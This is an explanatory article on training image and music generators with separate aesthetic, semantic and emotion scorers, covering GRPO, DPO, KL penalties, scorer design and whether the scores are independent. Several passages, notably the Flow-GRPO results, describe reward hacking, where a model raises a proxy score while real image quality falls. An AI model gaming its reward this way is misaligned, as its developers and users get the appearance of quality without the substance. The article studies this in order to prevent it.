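# Training a generative model on separate aesthetic, semantic and emotional scores: trade-offs, independence and reward hacking

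## How a generative model is trained on several separate scores

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces pictures from a written description, called the prompt. It gets most of its ability from a first stage of training, in which it learns only to reproduce the patterns in a very large collection of captioned images. This goal is a poor stand-in for what people want from a picture. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, connect the mismatch to faults such as malformed structures and inconsistent motion. They counted 13 papers from 2019 and 2020 on using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in visual generation, and 91 from 2024 and the first seven months of 2025.

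In this second stage of training, other networks score the pictures that the model generates, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring pictures more likely. These networks are scorers, which most papers call "reward models". Each score is a proxy, a number that stands in for a human judgment. People judge pictures on more than one criterion, or axis, so a developer may want separate scorers for, say, aesthetics, semantic fit (whether the picture shows what the prompt asked for) and emotion.

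*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that works with any number of scorers. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the current generator makes a group of images for each one. Every scorer gives every image a number, so twelve images and three scorers yield 36 numbers. The program reduces these to one value per image, which determines whether the image should become more or less likely and by how much, and updates the generator's weights to match. The updated generator then makes the images for the next batch. Xue and colleagues ran the loop on more than 10,000 prompts, with separate scorers for aesthetics and text-image fit, and others for the look and the motion of videos.

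### The generator and the scorer

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. In the first stage of training, developers mix a real image with random noise, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the noise level and the caption. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of what it predicts at each step, so that coarse structure comes first and fine detail last. Flow models, now the more common design, reach the same end by a simpler path. They place image and noise at the two ends of a straight line,

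xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁,

where x₀ is the image, x₁ is the noise and t runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity x₁ − x₀, the direction from picture to noise, and generation follows that direction backwards in small steps. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that the diffusion and flow accounts describe the same gradual change of one probability distribution into another, which is why one training method can usually serve both.

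Scorers often begin with pairwise choices. People look at two images for the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects such choices to scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Here r(A) is the score of image A. Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An image that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. To train the scorer, developers minimise −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over many recorded choices. Each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, most strongly when the scorer currently ranks them in the wrong order. Lai and colleagues point out that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. A score learned this way has no natural zero, and a 7 on one axis need not mean the same as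 a 7 on another.

### The penalty for drifting away

A generator that chased the score alone would soon leave the region where the score means anything. The usual objective therefore has two parts:

maximise (expected score) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting model, and it is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language models, gives two reasons for the penalty. The scorer is accurate only on outputs like the ones it learned from, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

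This objective has an exact solution. If q(x|c) is the starting model's probability of producing image x for prompt c, the best trained model is

p(x|c) = q(x|c) · exp(r(x,c)/β) / Z(c),

where Z(c) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula shows how sharply β matters. Take two images that the starting model produces equally often, one of them scoring a point higher. At β = 1 the trained model should produce the better one 2.7 times as often; at β = 0.1, about 22,000 times as often. A small β therefore buys high scores at the cost of variety, and Lai and colleagues warn that it also invites reward hacking.

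Reward hacking means raising a proxy score while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Flow-GRPO* when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with public weights, on GenEval, a test in which an object detector checks whether a picture shows the right number of objects in the right colours and places. Without a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95, while DeQA, an image-quality scorer not used in training, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 and an aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 4.93. With a well-chosen penalty, the model took longer to train but also reached 0.95, and DeQA fell only to 4.01 and the aesthetic score to 5.25.

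When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore, a scorer built from human choices between images, leaving out the penalty reduced variety but not image quality. Different random starts produced nearly the same picture, all in one style.

Xue and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference in performance without the penalty and left it out by default. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. In the GenEval experiment, the score used for training ended at 0.95 with or without the penalty, and only measures not used in training showed the harm of omitting it.

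### Learning from groups: GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, came to image generation from language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the intuition simply: the method compares several answers to the same question. For images, the generator makes G pictures for one prompt, and each picture receives an "advantage",

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

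Suppose four pictures score 5, 6, 6 and 7. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last picture more likely and the first less likely, and doesn't push the middle two in either direction. Each picture is compared only with others for the same prompt, so pictures for an easy prompt get no extra credit when they all score well. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this rescaling, called group normalisation, as the generic recipe for flow models.

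The advantage then has to change the network. Let ρ be the probability of a given denoising step under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that made the picture. GRPO maximises the average, over all pictures and steps, of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

from which a developer may subtract the KL penalty. The clipping removes any further gain once a step has become more than a fraction ε likelier or less likely in the favoured direction, and so stops one lucky picture from dragging the model a long way in a single update. The scorer sees only the finished picture. Every step on the way to it therefore gets the same advantage, including steps that had little to do with the result.

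Flow models are hard to train this way because they are deterministic, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. That leaves little to explore and no convenient step probabilities for ρ. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at every step and correct the velocity to keep the overall distribution of images the same. In their tests, a noise setting of 0.1 slowed learning, 0.7 worked well, and far too much noise ruined the images and brought the reward to zero. They also found that the model can learn from rough pictures. Cutting the denoising steps used in training from 40 to 10 made it more than four times faster, with no loss in the final score.

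GRPO still takes a lot of compute, because in its standard form each round of training needs new images from the current model. *OP-GRPO* (2026) aims to reduce this by training on images that earlier versions of the model made, with a correction for how much the model has changed since.

### Learning from pairs: DPO

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, does away with both the separate scorer and the repeated sampling. It needs only a fixed collection of pairs in which someone has marked a winner and a loser. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and solve it for the score:

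r(x,c) = β·log( p(x|c) / q(x|c) ) + β·log Z(c).

Any trained model thus implies a score, namely how much likelier it has made an output than the starting model did. The awkward term Z(c) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two outputs for the same prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the pairs alone:

loss = −log σ( β·[ log( p(w|c) / q(w|c) ) − log( p(l|c) / q(l|c) ) ] ),

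with w for the winner and l for the loser. In words, training widens the gap between how much the model has raised the winner's probability and how much it has raised the loser's, both measured from the starting model. Pairs that the implied score ranks wrongly count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters, since a version without it could make a language model degenerate.

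Calculating the probability that an image model will produce a particular picture takes a lot of computation, so Diffusion-DPO, the image version of the method, uses denoising errors instead. It adds noise to both pictures and trains the network to predict that noise more accurately than the starting model does for the winner, and less accurately for the loser.

DPO is simpler and more stable than GRPO, but it may also raise the target score much less. Xue and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 to score higher on HPS-v2.1, a scorer built on human ratings, which they used to measure aesthetics. GRPO raised the score from 0.239 to 0.365, while DPO raised it only to 0.241. Xue and colleagues developed the GRPO variant they tested, so they had a strong incentive to tune it well, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

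A preference pair also records only one overall verdict, so training on it may not improve every axis. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports separate scores for the image generator SDXL before and after Diffusion-DPO. On one set of test prompts, ImageReward (a general preference score) rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and the CLIP score, which measures how well picture and text match, rose from 0.361 to 0.372, but the aesthetic score stayed at 5.99. MaPO, another method in the same comparison, raised the aesthetic score to 6.12 and barely changed the CLIP score. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, add that a picture can win overall while losing on one axis, in which case the label trains the model toward the worse result on that axis.

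### More than one score

Training on one score can lower another. When Xue and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX on the aesthetic scorer alone, its images matched the text less closely and its accuracy on GenEval fell. Adding CLIP as a second scorer reversed both losses but reduced the aesthetic gain.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 (aesthetics) | CLIP (semantic fit) | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX, original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
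| FLUX, aesthetic scorer only | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| FLUX, both scorers | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

With the older Stable Diffusion v1.4, by contrast, training with the aesthetic scorer alone also raised the CLIP score, from 0.363 to 0.380. Whether two axes conflict seems to depend on the generator and how good it already is, as well as on the scorers. To use both scorers at once, Xue and colleagues normalised each score separately and added the resulting advantages, though this method has its own difficulties.

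The standard tool for comparing models on several axes is the Pareto front. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. The front consists of the models that no other model dominates, so no other candidate can improve one objective without degrading another (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *MapReduce LoRA*). In the table, FLUX with both scorers dominates the original FLUX. Neither it nor the version with only the aesthetic scorer, which has the higher HPS score, dominates the other, so both are on the front of these three models. The front rules out the original FLUX but doesn't determine which of the other two a developer should ship.

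The same thing happens with single images. In an invented example, a generator makes three images for the prompt "an empty playground after rain, melancholy", and three scorers rate each one. The emotion scorer places each image on two coordinates, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated it is). Its score is the negative of the distance to the target point for melancholy, so a perfect match scores zero. Higher is better for all three scores.

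| Image | Aesthetic (1–10) | Semantic (0–1) | Emotion (minus distance to target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| B | 6.2 | 0.90 | −2.4 |
| C | 5.4 | 0.75 | −0.5 |

Image A is the most beautiful, B depicts the prompt most faithfully, and C comes closest to the mood. Any two of these images form a conflicting pair, meaning that each beats the other on at least one axis. To name a single winner, a person would first have to decide what matters most.

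Keeping three scores instead of one assumes that the scores measure different things and that the exchange rates between them are known. If the emotion scorer mostly reacts to the same soft light and muted colour as the aesthetic scorer, the third column largely repeats the first, and the developer counts one quality twice. Until someone can say how many aesthetic points a gain of 0.1 in semantic fit is worth, the table gives a training program no basis for favouring A, B or C.

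## Building a scorer for aesthetics, one for meaning and one for emotion

A scorer learns to predict the judgments in its training labels, which may differ from the quality its name suggests. Most image scorers start from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers and a text into another, and it was trained to make the two lists similar when the picture and text belong together. To make a scorer, a builder trains a small network on top of these lists, or fine-tunes CLIP itself, to predict people's judgments of the pictures.

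### Aesthetics

The LAION aesthetic predictor, which many papers call the "aesthetic score", is built in the simplest way. People rated pictures from 1 to 10 by how much they liked them, and a small regression model learned to predict a picture's average rating from its CLIP embedding. Some of the ratings came from AVA, a collection of more than 250,000 photographs, and others from a set of AI-generated images. Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) note in *DRAGON*, a paper on music generation, that the AI-generated set held only 4,000 to 5,000 images when it was used to train the predictor. Current generators mostly score between 5 and 6, so half a point is a large gain. The predictor never receives the prompt, so it doesn't penalize a beautiful picture of the wrong subject, and it scores a picture the same way even when the prompt asks for a drab, badly lit snapshot.

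Google trained VILA, a scorer, first on comments that members of a photography site left under pictures, and then on ratings. Unlike ratings, comments often give reasons, such as soft light or a cluttered background. They also reflect the taste of hobby photographers.

HPS (Human Preference Score) and its successor HPS v2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. The training raises the chosen image's similarity to the prompt above the rejected one's. This similarity is the score, and it varies within a narrow range, so a gain of a few hundredths, like FLUX's in the *DanceGRPO* experiments, is large. People who pick a favourite consider beauty, fit to the prompt and visible flaws together, so a developer who uses HPS as the aesthetics score also rewards some semantic fit.

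### Meaning

CLIPScore needs no human judgments of generated pictures. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the prompt, with negative values set to zero. The original version also multiplies the result by 2.5, which many papers leave out. CLIP's only labels are web captions, so a high score means roughly that the prompt could have been a caption for the picture. In practice, scores lie close together, even for models as far apart on GenEval as the three FLUX versions in the *DanceGRPO* comparison. CLIP also compresses the whole prompt into one embedding, which keeps the subject matter but loses much of the grammar. For the same prompt, a picture of a red cube on a blue sphere can therefore get nearly the same score as one of a blue cube on a red sphere.

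VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) assigns to the answer "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. It handles word order and relations better than a single similarity score can. But a prompt with ten details still gets one number that doesn't show which detail is missing, and any mistake the model makes about the picture affects the score.

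GenEval's object detector was trained on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Fixed rules turn what it finds into a pass or a fail, so a developer can see exactly why a picture failed. But the detector recognises only 80 kinds of object, and GenEval has no rule for a prompt like "an empty playground after rain, melancholy". It may also pass an object that is deformed but still recognisable.

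### Emotion

Anyone building an emotion scorer has to decide what the emotion of a picture means. A picture can depict an emotion by showing someone laughing, for example. It can also express one through light, colour and setting, or make a viewer feel one. A photograph of a laughing clown in a dark, empty street depicts joy, expresses something closer to loneliness, and will frighten some viewers.

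Generators also mix up content and emotion. In *EmoCtrl*, Yang, Luo and Huang (2025) asked Stable Diffusion for a cake and for sadness, and it drew a cake with a crying face. They had wanted the scene and its atmosphere to convey the sadness. A scorer that relies on facial expressions would have given this image a high score for sadness.

Yang and colleagues use a category classifier. It divides a total probability of 1 among eight emotions: amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. The psychologist Joseph Mikels and colleagues drew up this list from people's reactions to a standard set of photographs, so it began as a record of what viewers feel. The main part of the reward is the probability of the target emotion. Because this is close to zero for most early pictures, they add a second part for polarity:

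polarity reward = α × (total probability of emotions on the target's side) − β × (total probability of emotions on the other side),

where the first four emotions count as positive and the last four as negative. Suppose the target is sadness and the classifier gives a picture 0.2 for sadness, 0.6 for fear and 0.2 for the positive emotions together. The main reward is only 0.2, but with α = β = 1 the polarity reward is 0.6. A frightening picture thus earns a good deal of credit for being sad.

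Such a classifier has no "neutral" category, so it assigns an emotion even to a picture of a filing cabinet. Its probability also measures confidence, not the strength of the emotion, so a mildly sad picture with obvious cues can score higher than a devastating one with subtle cues. There is little evidence that this reward helps. Adding the reward training to the rest of the system left the share of pictures with the right emotion unchanged at 64.64%, as measured by a classifier trained on the emotion dataset EmoSet. Fidelity to the requested content did rise, from 80.9% to 83.1%.

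Valence and arousal avoid the forced choice between categories. *EmoReward*, a system for emotional video, shows how much depends on the formula that turns the two coordinates into a score. With estimates v and a, and targets v\* and a\*, *EmoReward* (2026) gives the following score for fit to a target:

score = ½ × [(1 − |v − v\*|) + (1 − |a − a\*|)].

For a subdued target of v\* = 0.2 and a\* = 0.3, a cheerful clip with v = 0.9 and a = 0.8 scores 0.4, and a gloomy one with v = 0.3 and a = 0.5 scores 0.85. The default setting, however, ignores the target and uses v alone as the score, so the cheerful clip scores 0.9 and the gloomy one 0.3. Another part of the system measures depicted emotion from facial muscle movements, weighted by how often a face is in view, so it can't score a landscape without faces.

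*EmoFeedback²* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) has the most carefully documented emotion labels. Five people rated each image from 1 to 9 for valence and for arousal, without seeing the category EmoSet had assigned to it. If the five ratings had a standard deviation above 1.5, or their average was more than 1.5 points from a starting value based on the emotional associations of words, three more people rated the image. Shu and colleagues then dropped the highest and lowest of the eight ratings and averaged the other six. The whole process produced labels for 14,563 training images and 1,000 test images.

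The procedure yields stable labels partly by removing disagreement. Say five people rate an image's valence at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, and three extra raters give 3, 3 and 4. The procedure drops the 2 and the 8, and the label becomes 3.3. This is an improvement if the person who gave the 8 was careless, but if the picture does delight one viewer in eight, the scorer won't learn that.

A valence rating doesn't show whether the rater reported the picture's mood or their own feeling. Shu and colleagues also test on EMOTIC, a public dataset whose labels describe the people in each photograph, so the same two coordinates represent depicted emotion in that test set and something closer to mood in the other.

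Their scorer is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before giving the two numbers and a category. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding it when its estimate fell within half a point of the human label. The average error was 0.62 points, compared with 0.86 for a reward that grew smoothly with accuracy. A likely reason is that the human labels are themselves uncertain by about half a point, so training the model to match them more closely teaches it noise.

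Shu and colleagues compared the model's predictions with human ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient. It equals 1 only if every prediction matches the human rating exactly, so a model that ranks pictures correctly but rates them all two points too high scores below 1.

| Judge | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| The same vision-language model without emotion training | 0.481 | 0.426 |
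| CLIP-based valence–arousal regressor | 0.754 | 0.697 |
| Vision-language model with emotion training | 0.823 | 0.781 |

The trained model had the advantage of learning from labels that the same procedure produced, but its lead over the untrained version is too large for that alone to explain. A developer who asks a general-purpose model for valence and arousal should expect poor results. All three judges did worse on arousal than on valence.

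### Separate judgments or a long checklist

A builder can also have the same raters score several axes. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for aesthetics, semantic fit, detail quality and an overall verdict. They generated 607,541 images from 66,389 prompts and formed 918,315 pairs of images that shared a prompt. Three people rated both images in every pair from 1 to 5 on each of the four dimensions, and the ratings were then converted into a win, a loss or a tie. The instructions for aesthetics mention composition, light, colour and "atmosphere", so the aesthetic labels already include some of what an emotion scorer would look for.

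MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score) is a single model that takes the dimension as an input. A short list of words stands for each dimension, such as "light, color, clarity" for aesthetics and "quantity, attributes, position" for semantic fit. The model masks the prompt words that don't relate to the list and compares the image with the rest. For a prompt about an alpaca in a pink suit, the model attends mostly to "pink" when scoring aesthetics, and to "pink suit" and where the animal is when scoring semantic fit.

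The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs in which each scorer picked the same winner as the raters. Every scorer except MPS has only one score, which Zhang and colleagues compared with the raters' choices on all four dimensions.

| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Semantic fit | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
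| ImageReward | 67.5 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 58.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| HPS v2 | 65.5 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The old single-purpose scorers come out surprisingly well. On aesthetics the LAION predictor is one point behind MPS, and on semantic fit CLIP is about as close, though neither learned from these raters. PickScore, which learned from overall choices, does equally well on both axes and excels at neither. MPS has a big lead only on detail, where the others are not far above a coin toss. (The HPS v2 row needs some caution. Zhang and colleagues print figures for the original HPS that agree with it to within 0.01 points on every dimension, which is hard to believe of two models with different training data.)

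Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, broke the judgment into much smaller pieces. Their raters worked through 18 aspects of each image, with graded options that translate into 61 yes/no questions, or 64 for videos. This gave 3 million answers on 48,000 images and 2 million on 33,000 videos. A vision-language model learned to answer the questions, and the final score is a sum:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₁x₆₁,

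where x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The weights come from a separate set of 44,000 image pairs in which people had chosen an overall winner. Xu and colleagues fit them by logistic regression on the difference between the two images' answers, which is the Bradley-Terry model with R as the score. Anyone can then read off which answers made one picture beat another.

A weighted sum of the answers to one dimension's questions gives a score for that dimension. But the weights come from people's overall choices, so the score measures how much the dimension contributes to their general liking. MPS instead has separate labels for each dimension.

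The raters gave the same yes/no answer about 89% of the time, for both images and videos. That is good, but it means less if most answers to a question are the same, because two people who each say "yes" at random nine times in ten will agree 82% of the time. Xu and colleagues had to rebalance the answers to each question before training, so some questions probably had mostly one answer.

Their comparison with other scorers uses two sets of human choices between images, HPDv2 (the dataset behind HPS v2) and their own MonetBench, which has 500 image pairs. The figures are again the percentage of pairs in which a scorer picks the image people preferred, with ties left out for MonetBench.

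| Scorer | HPDv2 | MonetBench |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 69.7 | 56.5 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 57.6 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3 | 55.6 |
| MPS | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| VisionReward | 81.7 | 59.5 |

Every scorer's accuracy drops sharply on MonetBench, and MPS falls to chance. This may be because SDXL made all the MonetBench images, whereas HPDv2 mixes strong and weak generators whose pictures are easy to tell apart. If so, MonetBench is closer to the conditions of training, when a scorer must rank several pictures from one model. VisionReward leads PickScore by about two points on MonetBench, which is within the sampling error for 500 pairs. The checklist has a clearer advantage on six-second videos, where it picked 72.1% of winners and the next best scorer picked 62.5%. It includes questions about motion, which image scorers can't judge from single frames.

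### Scorers for music

Music has far fewer labels. Bai and colleagues collected 2,301 ratings from 63 people for 1,676 pieces, about 16 hours of audio. Because they had so little data, they asked for one overall rating from 1 to 5 instead of rating the quality of the music and its fit to the prompt separately. Their scorer feeds the audio into CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, and predicts the rating from CLAP's output without using the prompt. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings on held-out pieces. A comparable image scorer reached 0.61 with about 16,000 rated images.

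They also measured the rank correlation among pieces for the same prompt, which image papers often omit, and found it was 0.48. A scorer can do well across prompts just by learning that some kinds of prompt lead to better-liked music, but this doesn't help in training, which compares outputs for the same prompt. Several versions of the scorer had nearly the same overall correlation but clearly different correlations within prompts, so the usual test would not have shown the difference.

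Bai and colleagues took two precautions because the scorer would be used to train a generator. They brought every clip to the same peak volume so that the generator could not raise its score by getting louder, although this made the scorer slightly less accurate. They also included 119 pieces by human musicians in the scorer's training data, so that it would cover some music better than the generator could yet make. After training, the generator's predicted score was higher than before for 85% of prompts, but listeners preferred the new version in only 60% of comparisons. A version trained without ratings, only to resemble a library of human-made music, did just as well with listeners.

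*DiffRhythm+* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used two existing scorers to choose training pairs for a song generator. The main one, SongEval, can't handle instrumental music, so the paper used Audiobox-Aesthetics for that and converted its 1–10 scale to SongEval's 1–5. The conversion matches the ends of the two scales, but a 4 may not mean the same on both. Audiobox also scored some generated songs higher for enjoyment than real recordings (7.35 against 7.16). It scored DiffRhythm+ above a rival model, YuE, but the 30 human listeners rated YuE higher.

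### Choices for the builder

Zhang and colleagues compared a joint MPS model, trained on the labels for all four dimensions, with four separate copies, each trained only on the labels for its own dimension. The separate copies were less accurate on every dimension, by 0.7 points overall, about 3 to 4 on aesthetics and semantic fit, and 8 on detail. The emotion scorer in *EmoFeedback²* also improved when it had to name a category as well as estimate valence and arousal. Sharing a model has a drawback for anyone who wants separate axes, because a flaw in the shared part can push several scores in the same direction.

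Any design needs separate labels for each score from the start. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained a music scorer on overall preferences. Its scores correlated well with musical quality (a rank correlation of 0.61) but poorly with how well the music fit the prompt (0.25). Subtracting the score without the prompt from the score with it failed to recover a measure of fit. A small new model trained on about 900 clips labelled for fit did better.

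Kim and colleagues argue for comparisons over ratings because raters use a scale differently from one another and drift over time, whereas a comparison only requires choosing the better of two clips. This is plausible, but their results don't settle it. A scorer trained on SongEval's ratings beat theirs on all four outside tests, by one to nine points. When they switched to a stronger audio encoder, their scorer won on two of the four, so the encoder may matter as much as the form of the labels. Zhang and colleagues collected ratings for pairs of images but kept only which image in each pair scored higher. This cancels out a rater's harshness, but a 5 against a 1 then counts the same as a 4 against a 3.

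The choice of raters also limits how accurate any scorer can appear. In Kim and colleagues' study, two of the researchers judged 30 pairs of clips from a public voting site without seeing the votes. They agreed with each other on 26 pairs, but with the original voters on only 19 and 21. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that their scorer, with 72% accuracy on such votes, may be doing about as well as another person would. SongEval's raters were professional musicians, and the two researchers are hardly typical listeners either. Zhang and colleagues disqualified candidates whose trial ratings often departed from the majority, which removes careless raters but also people with unusual taste. That filter is reasonable for semantic fit, where there is usually a right answer, but a scorer for what viewers feel needs ratings from people with unusual taste too.

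## Testing whether the three scores are independent

Three scorers can each predict human judgments well and still give largely redundant scores. A paper that calls its scores independent may be making any of three claims. The statistical claim is that the scores are uncorrelated, so a picture's aesthetic score doesn't help predict its emotional score. The preferential claim is that a gain in one score is equally valuable whatever the other scores are. The control claim is that the generator can change one score without changing the others.

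None of these kinds of independence implies another. Brightness and sharpness tend to rise together in people's photographs because good light helps with both, but editing software can adjust each separately. Palette and mood can vary independently across a collection of pictures even if the value of a bright palette depends entirely on the mood.

### Correlation between the scores

Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, measured how closely ImageReward, the general preference score, follows the LAION aesthetic predictor. They took pictures that people had preferred and made damaged copies of each with blur, noise, warping and similar effects. Across images, the two scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.68. The correlation was 0.65 for margins, the differences in score between the two pictures in a pair, which are closer to what matters in training.

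Bansal and colleagues conclude that the scores are related but complementary. Squaring the correlation of 0.68 gives 0.46, so each score accounts for a little under half of the variance in the other. The rest may reflect a second quality or error, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which. The damaged copies probably raise the correlation, because blur lowers almost any score. Undamaged pictures from a single generator might show a much weaker correlation. ImageReward was also trained on overall verdicts, so the result provides little evidence about whether aesthetics and semantic fit are independent, and none about emotion.

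The labels that Zhang and colleagues collected imply that, leaving ties aside, the more beautiful picture and the one with the better semantic fit were different pictures in at least one pair in seven. The CLIP score matched the semantic label almost 15 percentage points more often than it matched the aesthetic label, and that gap can come only from pairs in which the two labels differ.

However, even the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, picked the semantic winner well over half the time. Four-fifths of the pairs compare images from two different generators, and a stronger generator tends to make images that are both prettier and more faithful to the prompt. This would make the axes correlate across the dataset even if they were independent within one model's outputs.

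For emotion, the best evidence comes from psychology. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, asked 757 people how much beauty they felt in photographs from a set of 900, for which an earlier study had collected ratings of valence (pleasantness) and arousal. Average beauty had a correlation of 0.75 with valence and 0.16 with arousal. Some unpleasant photographs were still rated beautiful, such as one of a tornado that scored 5.7 for beauty and 2.7 for pleasantness on seven-point scales, but all the very pleasant photographs were rated beautiful.

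The wording of the valence question probably weakened the link. *Tracking two pleasures*, which uses the same photographs, points out that valence ratings reflect whether the content is good or bad, so a sinking ship gets a low rating even if its colours please the eye. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) instead asks people to rate nine emotions they personally feel and each picture's overall aesthetics, but leaves the relation between the two for later research.

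Training usually rewards closeness to a target emotion rather than pleasantness, which can reverse the correlation between the emotional and aesthetic scores. When a prompt asks for joy, the more pleasant of two pictures scores higher on emotion and probably on aesthetics too. When a prompt asks for grief, the less pleasant picture scores higher on emotion but probably lower on aesthetics. If half the prompts ask for joy and half for grief, the correlation across all prompts can be near zero even when the two scores are strongly correlated within each half.

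Pooling raters can also hide how two scores are related. *Statistical image properties predict aesthetic ratings in abstract paintings* reports overall correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 between ratings of how harmonious and how interesting a picture was, but the average correlation was 0.47 in one group of raters and −0.34 in another. A linear correlation can miss a curved relationship. For Brielmann and Pelli's photographs of objects, a straight line predicting beauty from arousal explained none of the variance in beauty, but a curve explained 18%.

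Even a moderate correlation changes what a combined score rewards. Suppose aesthetics and emotion have a correlation of 0.65, semantic fit is uncorrelated with both, and a developer standardises the three scores and adds them with equal weights. The total then has a correlation of 0.80 with aesthetics and with emotion, but only 0.48 with semantic fit. Semantic fit therefore has much less influence on which picture scores highest.

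### Halo effects in the labels

Some of the agreement between scores may come from a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a thing affects their judgment of its separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on different qualities were implausibly similar.

The cleanest measurements come from experiments that change one quality of a picture and record which ratings change. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) applied a beauty filter to photographs of 462 faces. Each of the 2,748 participants rated a few of the pictures, and none saw both versions of the same face. The filter raised ratings of attractiveness, but also of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. A filter can't make anyone more intelligent, so the higher intelligence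 ratings are a halo effect. The happiness ratings are harder to interpret, since the filter may have slightly altered some expressions. Either way, an emotion scorer trained on such ratings would learn to give prettier faces higher happiness scores.

Emotion affects judgments of beauty as well. Valuch, Pelowski and colleagues (2023), in *Let's put a smile on that face*, made two versions of 80 artificial portraits, one neutral and one with a slight, closed-mouth smile. In two experiments with 56 people each, they told participants to judge the beauty of the image rather than the attractiveness of the person. Participants still rated the smiling versions as more beautiful.

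This may not be a mistake by the participants. If a smile makes a portrait more beautiful to people, the aesthetic labels should reflect that, and the two qualities are linked in the viewer. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of interview ratings, separates the halo effect into valid and illusory parts and warns that removing all of it can do more harm than good.

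Judging one criterion at a time, as the AI judges do in the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), is a common precaution, but it may not be enough. Valuch and colleagues collected ratings of beauty and attractiveness together in one experiment and in separate blocks in the other, and the correlation between them was about 0.4 both times. Using different people for each axis is safer. Brielmann and Pelli's correlation of 0.75 between beauty and valence can't come from a halo effect within individual raters, because different groups gave the two ratings. Zhang and colleagues' raters, by contrast, entered all four ratings for a pair of images on one form.

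However, labels can correlate because the traits themselves do, so a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines AI scoring of essays, where a good writer is often good at several things. The judges' scores for different traits had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. Once the analysis allowed for the real link between the traits, the average correlation was 0.26.

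Automated image judges have a similar fault, which *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls holistic bias. Of the pictures that people had rated 3 or lower out of 5 on a particular quality, the model gave 44.4% a score of 4 or higher when it scored them directly. That share fell to 8.6% with the paper's own system, which first breaks the quality into questions about visible details. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because the system confines every score to the range between the human ratings of two reference images. If the higher-rated reference image were rated below 4, no picture could score 4, and the error rate would be zero however poor the judgments were.

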